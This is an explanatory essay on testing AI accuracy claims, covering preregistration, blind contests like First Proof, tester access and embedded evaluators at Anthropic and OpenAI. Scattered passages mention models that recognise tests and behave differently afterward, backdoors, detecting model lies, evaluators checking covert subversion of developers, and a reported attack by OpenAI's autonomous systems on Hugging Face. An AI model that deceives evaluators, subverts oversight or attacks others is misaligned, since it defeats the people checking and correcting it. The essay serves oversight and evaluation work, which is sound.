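Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 later trials were all registered before publication, and only 2 (8 percent) found such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far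 below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison can't show that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to improve outcomes, and the institute had begun to get more directly involved in running trials.

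The paper's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when the registry opened, so they can't have been registered before they began. Their investigators may well have fixed the main outcomes in an unpublished protocol. If so, the protocol constrained them, and the registry only made that constraint visible.

### When nobody checks

A registered plan is of little use unless someone compares it with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The journals had all endorsed guidelines that call for authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials broke these guidelines. Some of the breaches were minor, but 13 trials failed to report a planned main outcome. The trial reports included an average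 of five undeclared new outcomes, and authors reported only 55 percent of their planned secondary outcomes.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Some editors disagreed with the standard itself. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results. That may be true of a particular trial, but readers can judge it only if the authors declare the switch. (Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study at the end and said so, which is all that the guidelines ask.)

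An internal analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results on the registry for 29.6 percent of the clinical trials whose results very probably had to be reported by law. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Its most recent formal warnings went to two companies in October, according to Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

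A registry for AI tests would have the same weakness unless someone had the job of checking reports against plans. Checking should be quicker than it is for clinical trials, because an accuracy test may have only one planned outcome. The COMPare team had to trace an average of about 14 per trial, and needed between one and seven hours for each trial.

### Predictions lodged before the answers are public

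Readers of a registered study still have to trust that the researchers hadn't looked at the data before they registered. In a blind prediction contest, the contestants can't see the answers, because nobody has published them. The best-known example is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which biologists have held every two years since 1994.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP's organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories will soon work out, or have just worked out but not yet published. Contestants receive the amino acid sequences and submit their predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Contestants may submit up to five predictions for each protein, but they must mark one as their first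 choice. The main rankings use that one, so contestants can't make five guesses and take credit for the best.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 at CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, far ahead of the other entries. DeepMind did not choose the proteins or the scoring method, so biologists had little reason to suspect that the score overstated the system's accuracy.

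Testers of accuracy claims can borrow the idea by using material that doesn't exist when they file the plan. If people start writing the human-written samples for a detector test only after the plan is filed, the tester can't have tried those samples beforehand, and the developer can't have trained on them.

### What a registration for an AI test should contain

For the invented text detector that claims 98 percent accuracy, a short registration could look like this.

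| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4, default settings, through the public website, March 1 to 5 |
| Test set | Fingerprint of the file that holds the 400 texts and their labels |
| Metric | Share of the 400 texts labeled correctly; a "mixed" verdict counts as an error |
| Pass mark | At least 387 correct |
| Exclusions | None; if the site gives no verdict, one retry, then an error |
| Attempts | One run, after two pilot runs on 50 other texts |
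| Publication | All texts and verdicts within 60 days, whatever the result |

If the texts don't exist yet, the plan can give the rule for obtaining them, and the tester can add the fingerprint just before the first run.

Vaccaro proposes a longer template, in which researchers report the date they accessed the model as well as its exact version, because a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. They also include the prompts word for word and, if a language model does the grading, that model's version and instructions. They have to disclose their pilot work, such as how many prompts they tried. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on the last isn't necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen it because it gave the expected answer.

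The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file that matches it. The tester publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards. Anyone can then run the function on the file and confirm that the tester hasn't swapped any texts.

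However, anyone who can guess the file's contents can check the guess against its fingerprint. Ten multiple-choice answers with four options each allow only about a million combinations, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. A tester could also fingerprint several plans and later reveal only the convenient one, so the fingerprints should go in a public registry that shows every plan the tester has filed.

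A success means little without the number of attempts. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems, 63 percent of them full solutions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call this "insanely impressive" but point out that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. It therefore produced results on 9 percent of them, whereas an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe announced AI solutions in general as "a numerator without a denominator." For their benchmark, they chose 68 open problems in advance, gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem, and reported all the results. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

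A duty to publish would rule out arrangements like the one at Vals AI, where vendors can withdraw before their results come out.

### AI studies that registered a plan

AI research venues did not require preregistration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), but some researchers do it anyway. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave out medical information that patients need. Its team publicly registered a plan before collecting the main data, and later published a table comparing the plan with what they did. They added a one-line instruction to questions they had planned to send alone, replaced one statistical test with a description, and never ran one of the planned checks. The table lets readers judge how much these changes matter. By contrast, in the drug trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, authors declared only 14 percent of their new outcomes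 as new.

Other registrations offer weaker guarantees. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze the plan for its third study on October 26, 2026, recorded the plan's SHA-256 hash, and only then opened the sealed test items. But the plan is stored in the research team's own code repository, where the owner can alter the dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that its plan was time-stamped before the paper went online, but that alone doesn't show that the plan came before the data.

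### First Proof

The closest thing to CASP for language models is First Proof, which a group of mathematicians started in February 2026. They published ten questions from their own research and posted the answers in encrypted form, keeping them encrypted until February 13. None of the answers had appeared online before. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) explains that AI systems search the literature so well that a test on published problems can't easily show whether a system solved a problem or found an existing solution.

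The sealed answers dealt with that problem. But in the first round, the organizers didn't enforce their rule against human mathematical help or grade the solutions. OpenAI entered a model it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested retrying promising strategies, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The company thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably right. It had initially counted problem 2 as well, but changed its mind after seeing the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Scientific American reported that some other entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between people and AI systems.

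For the second round, in June, the organizers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of four systems got one attempt at ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. The organizers labeled the solutions with random animal names, and 30 expert referees graded them without knowing which system had written each one. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems.

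The mathematicians who supplied the problems had also filed statements about how hard the problems were and how the proofs worked. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a geometry problem, wrote that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognize that his earlier paper was relevant and adapt its argument. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his paper. Because Schwartz had written this beforehand, nobody could accuse him of belittling the result afterward.

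The June round also shows why a test plan needs a rule for failed runs. A technical fault left ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, without a result for problem 6, while ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry.

First Proof (2026) reported that in the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Wrong answers now lost points, so leaving a question blank was better than guessing. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) names the models behind each system and links to the code, logs and referee reports. Ten problems are too few for a precise score. The 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 98 percent for nine out of ten, and from about 40 to 89 percent for seven.

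### Objections to fixing the plan

Developers release new models so often that a test plan naming a specific version can be out of date before the test begins. The simplest solution is to register a rule for choosing the version, such as "whichever version the website serves by default on March 1."

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard that relies on the fast pace of model releases. Researchers settle on a method using current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first of those to come out, so they can't have tuned the method to that model. The team tried this on tasks with known answers, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, where the true share should be zero. Seven setups had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of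 them did not produce one on the next model, Grok 4.20.

Seven is a small number, and a small error was enough to count as a false result. In the other task, which compared 100 pairs of food diaries, the true figure was 50 percent and a setup counted as misleading at 53 percent, although statistical significance would have required 59. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the method stops large distortions. The method also doesn't suit every accuracy claim, because customers want to know about the version on sale rather than its successor. It works better for repeat testing, where a tester registers one plan and runs it on each new release.

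The case for registering an experiment is stronger when it costs little, because expense no longer stops anyone from trying a hundred versions and reporting one. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the other 99. But Vaccaro quotes other researchers who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

A tester can also run everything in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about their pilot work, though a public record makes lying riskier. Testing before registration is a bigger problem for AI than for drug trials, where the data don't exist until patients have taken the drug. Using test texts written after the registration date would largely prevent this.

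Testers often learn most from things they hadn't planned to look for. First Proof's referees noticed that AI systems tended to write out the routine steps of a proof in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, which no pass mark would have revealed. Preregistration allows this kind of probing as long as testers label the results as exploratory and keep them separate from the confirmatory results, which come from the tests specified in the plan.

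Suppose the detector's tester notices that 12 of its 28 errors were on recipes. If the tester compares enough kinds of blog post, one will usually look bad by chance, so the tester reports the pattern as exploratory and leaves the verdict on the 98 percent claim unchanged. If the pattern seems important, the tester can register a second test, with 200 fresh recipes and its own pass mark, before telling anyone that the detector fails on recipes.

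## Getting access to the system under test

A tester with a registered plan still needs access to the product. A developer that controls the supply can refuse, attach conditions, or hand over a version that works better than the one its customers get. Testers in other sectors avoid these problems by buying the product anonymously, having developers send it to a sealed laboratory, or using a legal right to test products already in use.

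### Buying it like any other customer

Consumer Reports, an American magazine, buys the products it tests through shoppers who don't reveal whom they work for. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-test body, buys cars from dealers. The manufacturer can't veto the test or prepare a special car for it. But the tester has to pay for a car that the test will destroy, must wait until the car is on sale, and learns only what a buyer can learn.

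Testers can check many AI accuracy claims with an ordinary paid account. If a company tells customers that its text detector is 98 percent accurate, the version that matters is the one those customers use, and running 400 texts through it costs little.

Some products are harder to get access to. Epic's sepsis model runs inside a hospital's record system, so outside researchers need a hospital to work with them. In 2024 Thomson Reuters turned down requests from Magesh and colleagues to test its Westlaw research tool, and gave them access only after they published results for another of its products.

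The tester also has to show that the version tested was the one on sale. The app that customers use may add instructions, search tools or filters to the model that programmers access through an API, so the two can perform differently. The tester should therefore record the exact product and subscription. Rerunning a few texts at the end can help show whether anything changed during the test.

If the developer supplied the account, a colleague can open a second one as an ordinary customer and compare the two. Suppose the supplied account gets 98 percent of 400 texts right, and the ordinary account gets 93 percent of another 400. The standard error of the difference is √(0.98 × 0.02/400 + 0.93 × 0.07/400), or about 1.5 points. The 5-point gap is more than three times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. Running the same texts through both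 accounts would reveal even smaller differences.

### Contracts that forbid publishing results

In 1983 the computer scientist David DeWitt and two colleagues published speed tests of database systems, and Oracle's did poorly. Oracle then added a license term that forbids customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied it, and people in the field call such terms DeWitt clauses. To avoid trouble, database researchers often call a product they have tested "System X," so readers can't use the results to check that product's advertising.

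In 2003 a New York court barred the antivirus company Network Associates from using a clause that banned customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The judge objected mainly because the wording could make customers think the ban came from the law rather than from the company. The ruling therefore doesn't void such bans, known as DeWitt clauses, in general.

The best-known AI developers had not copied the clause as of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms restricted the use of their services to build competing models, but did not ban publishing benchmark results. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which rent out many companies' models, allowed customers to publish results if they disclosed enough for others to repeat the test, which a good tester would do anyway, and let the cloud company test the customers' products in return. The second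 condition might deter a rival, but it would not burden a university.

Smaller vendors are probably the greater risk, because contracts for business software often include a standard clause that bans benchmarking. Vendors also change their terms, so a tester should read them before buying and keep a dated copy.

### Sending the software to a sealed laboratory

NIST tests face recognition software on its own computers. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, developers sign an agreement, fit their software to a standard interface, encrypt it and send NIST a download link. They pay nothing. For a 2019 report on differences between demographic groups, NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs.

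*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), sets out the rules for NIST's test. NIST gives developers no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it processes or contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports. Before the main test, NIST runs the software on a few validation images and checks that the output is identical to what the developer got, so that a developer can't blame a bad score on the laboratory's setup.

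NIST lets developers submit new software to a given test only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the test data. Without that limit, a developer could submit hundreds of slightly different versions and keep the changes that raised its score, even without seeing the test photographs. NIST kept the same interval after renaming the tests. Developers also cannot take part anonymously, because NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* requires them to accept that NIST will publish their results under their names.

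Sealed testing, unlike anonymous buying, may measure a version that customers never get. In a related test for fingerprint software, NIST accepts submissions that are neither in production use nor on sale. The validation check shows that NIST is running the software the developer sent, but not that customers get the same software. The tests are also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay out.

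A text detector or a sepsis model could go through the same process, since either would run on a laboratory's own machines. This would suit tests on patient records, which often can't leave the institution that holds them. Large language models are much harder to test this way, because a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are its developer's most valuable secret, and running the model takes expensive specialized hardware.

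If the model stays on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so a held-out test set may not stay secret for long. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from testers. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer that even its owner can't look into, could in principle protect both. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think these tools must probably become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Until then, the simplest protection is to write new questions for every test.

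### A legal right to test products in use

Before Volkswagen's diesel cheating came to light in 2015, European approval tests relied heavily on cars that manufacturers supplied for testing. Under EU Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, national authorities must also test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

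A manufacturer can't refuse such a test, and the result no longer depends on a carefully prepared prototype alone. But governments have to pass the law and then keep paying for laboratories and staff. The tests also come late, when thousands of people may already be driving the car.

In AI, a right like this would be most useful for products that a tester can neither buy nor move to a laboratory, such as hospital alarms or software that employers use to screen applicants. An approved tester could compare a hospital alarm's live scores with what later happened to the patients. Testers would also find products that worked well at launch but got worse as conditions changed.

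### What black-box, grey-box and white-box access add

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as being able to see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or to train it further on chosen examples.

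Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are calculated by comparing outputs with correct answers, so black-box access is enough to measure them. Grey-box access can make the measurement more efficient. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 60 percent of the time. A black-box tester who asks the question 25 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 10 points, while a grey-box tester who can see the model's probabilities may be able to read the 60 percent directly. Neither repeated runs nor access to probabilities removes the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of questions.

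Deeper access is more useful for finding rare failures than for measuring average accuracy. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box testers can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs and can't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. These limitations are serious for safety testing but matter less for a claim about average accuracy, because a random sample can represent inputs that the tester never tries.

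One invented citation is enough to refute the claim that a system "never invents a citation," and a tester can find it with only a paid account. But if a tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no invented citations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). White-box access may help the tester find a failure, but not prove that there are none.

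Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, gives another reason to examine a model's internals. A model that can recognize a test might behave well during it and differently afterward, which would weaken any evidence from outputs alone. Apollo would itself benefit from deeper access, but the concern is legitimate. For an accuracy claim, the first remedy is to make the test inputs look like ordinary use, which doesn't require access to the internals.

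### Three access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean "best practice," "the state of the art" or something "more innovative," but the Code doesn't specify what a tester should get. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these three standards, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

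| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Standing instructions; topics in the training data; brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; further training | Detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
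| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations and gradients | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives a tester much more than a paid account does, and more time than evaluators have often had. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. However, a developer may change the model considerably during a long test before release, so the tester has to repeat at least part of the test on the released version.

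Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They inferred the levels from public information and acknowledged that people can read the Code differently, so a developer that provides AL1 can't assume it has complied.

The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and fit accuracy claims poorly. Someone checking a published accuracy figure would have little use for gradients but would want the full internal test reports, which might show whether the company ran the test ten times and published the best result. Only AL3 includes those reports. Charnock and colleagues don't require a company to give the same level of access to everything, so it could show a tester its complete test records without giving access to the model's internals.

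### How much access, data and computing power a tester needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far one of these resources can replace another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was.

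The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because the outputs already contain the information needed, and the auditor only needs enough of them. They did not test accuracy claims, but the same is probably true of accuracy, since it is also an average over outputs.

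On the second task, the probe had to detect a developer that secretly returned the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (an area under the curve of 0.50), however many queries they had. With full access to the model's internals, their area under the curve rose to about 0.69 on average. An accuracy tester who suspects this kind of cheating can check for it more easily by sending the same inputs through an account the developer doesn't know about.

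The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, the probes averaged 0.90. Adding access to a single internal layer raised the average to 0.98, and with that layer even 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing. But probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and for one new kind, more access to the model made them worse.

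The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, built for the study, so the exact numbers won't carry over to commercial products. Better auditing methods might also get more out of the same resources. Still, the study suggests a useful compromise for accuracy testing. A developer that won't give access to its model's internals can offer free queries and lift its usage limits, and the tester may lose very little by accepting.

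### The security case against wide access

Developers worry that a tester, or someone who steals the tester's password, could copy the model, leak its secrets or use it to cause harm. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google. Their matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. The extract below includes the ratings for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

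| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | High |
| Internal test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |

Even query access carries a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy of a model on its answers. Access to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind overall, because someone could remove the safety training or plant a backdoor.

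The closest real case to a leak through outside testers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples in the RUSI paper involve employees, criminals or customers rather than evaluators. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and call the ratings indicative. They based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, including three workshops.

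The matrix also rates how dangerous each kind of access is in itself, rather than how much danger a tester adds. Every paying customer already has query access, so the "high" rating for jailbreaks is a reason to protect the product, but hardly a reason to stop someone from measuring its accuracy through an account anyone can buy. The security case against giving testers weights or training data is much stronger, but testing an accuracy claim rarely requires either.

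When a tester needs more access, Hurel and colleagues favor targeted safeguards over blanket restrictions. They recommend passwords that expire automatically, secure enclaves for work with model weights, and background checks on staff. They also suggest that developers log and review testers' sessions, and that contracts require testers to destroy data afterward. The last two measures can damage an accuracy test, because a developer that reviews the sessions will see the held-out questions, and a tester who has destroyed the outputs can't answer a challenge to the result. A contract could instead restrict the logs to security staff who don't work on the model, and let the tester keep all questions, answers and scores.

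### Why access alone is not evidence

Outside evaluators can have generous access and still produce little evidence that readers can rely on. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that key AI companies have committed to letting outsiders examine their operations. Evidence for an accuracy claim requires a test that the claim could fail and a result that others can check. A tester who spends a month studying a model's internals but may publish only what the company approves gives customers less reliable evidence than one who runs 400 registered texts through a paid account.

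If someone else runs the model, a third-party tester has to trust that the outputs are complete and come from the first attempt. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. It found that evaluators who designed a test but relied on others for computing power or model access had at most partial independence. In one joint test in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models.

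AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, says evaluators who work inside AI companies should have full editorial control and be open about their methods and the access they had. An outsider testing through a paid account already has editorial control, unless the contract includes a DeWitt clause, which bars customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission.

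The table below lists the minimum access needed to test each common type of claim, assuming the tester has a fixed plan and is free to publish.

| Type of claim | Least sufficient access |
|---|---|
| "98 percent accurate on blog posts" | Paid account, with the version and date recorded |
| "Our agent completes 80 percent of tasks" | Paid account, with the tools and budget that customers get |
| "Never invents a citation" | Paid account to refute it; no access can prove it |
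| Accuracy on confidential images or records | Sealed laboratory, or a copy that runs where the data is held |
| Accuracy of a hospital's sepsis alarm | The hospital's live scores and patient outcomes |
| Accuracy of an unreleased model | Early query access, then a repeat on the released version |
| "We published our only test run" | The developer's complete internal test records |
| "We trained the model on blog posts" | Training records, or permission to search the training data |
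| "The model had never seen the test questions" | Permission to search the training data; a paid account and new questions can only raise suspicion |
| "The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it" | Probably white-box access, and even that may not settle it |

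## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some evidence about an AI system exists only in its developer's records, such as how many times the company ran a test before publishing the score. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators work in their offices and look at some of those records. The evaluators are checking safety claims, for instance that a model does not secretly work against its developer, rather than advertised accuracy figures. But a tester checking an accuracy claim from the inside would need a similar contract and would probably have the same arguments about it.

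### From the September pledges to the first agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff, and said Anthropic would go ahead without waiting for its competitors. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in full and criticizes it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

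Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many people were alarmed about AI at the time, partly because OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord's signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much looser than employee-like access, because a company can partner with an auditor and still show it very little.

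Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for the same access as a company's own assessors, direct contact with its board, and protection from retaliation. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists METR among the Forum's members, so at least one of the groups behind the letter stood to do the evaluations itself. Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix a problem before the assessors publish it.

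Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and has company equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

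OpenAI's program followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behavior. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

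Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, so Goodfire is not an independent check in the same sense as the other three.

The table compares the main terms of the METR team at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

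| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models and training checkpoints; relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; the models' raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
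| Contact with staff | Workspace in Anthropic's offices | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others who approach Apollo | Workspace at OpenAI; a point of contact for disputes |
| Questions | METR's own risk assessments and reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Four agreed claims about subversion | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can cut non-public information but can't veto conclusions | OpenAI can ask to cut confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can ask to cut non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
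| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted material | Apollo can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce can report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and the effect |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | The same; OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts |

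### What the company can cut from a report

Redaction terms determine how much of the evidence reaches the public. OpenAI used to have nearly complete control over this. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. They also class the contract's terms as confidential, so evaluators might not have been free to disclose any limits OpenAI had placed on their access.

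The new terms are better. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency," as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's work there.

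Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of such a contract. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the unredacted findings. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models.

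METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

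That table is useful because readers might otherwise have assumed that the published evidence was complete. But they still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Such evidence benefits most from a second opinion. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is legitimate, though a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any detail of its research.

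### When employees' statements can be published

People who work at a company often know things that its documents leave out. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that the team ran a test ten times and reported the best run. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the other nine runs in the logs. The companies call formal confirmation attestation. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

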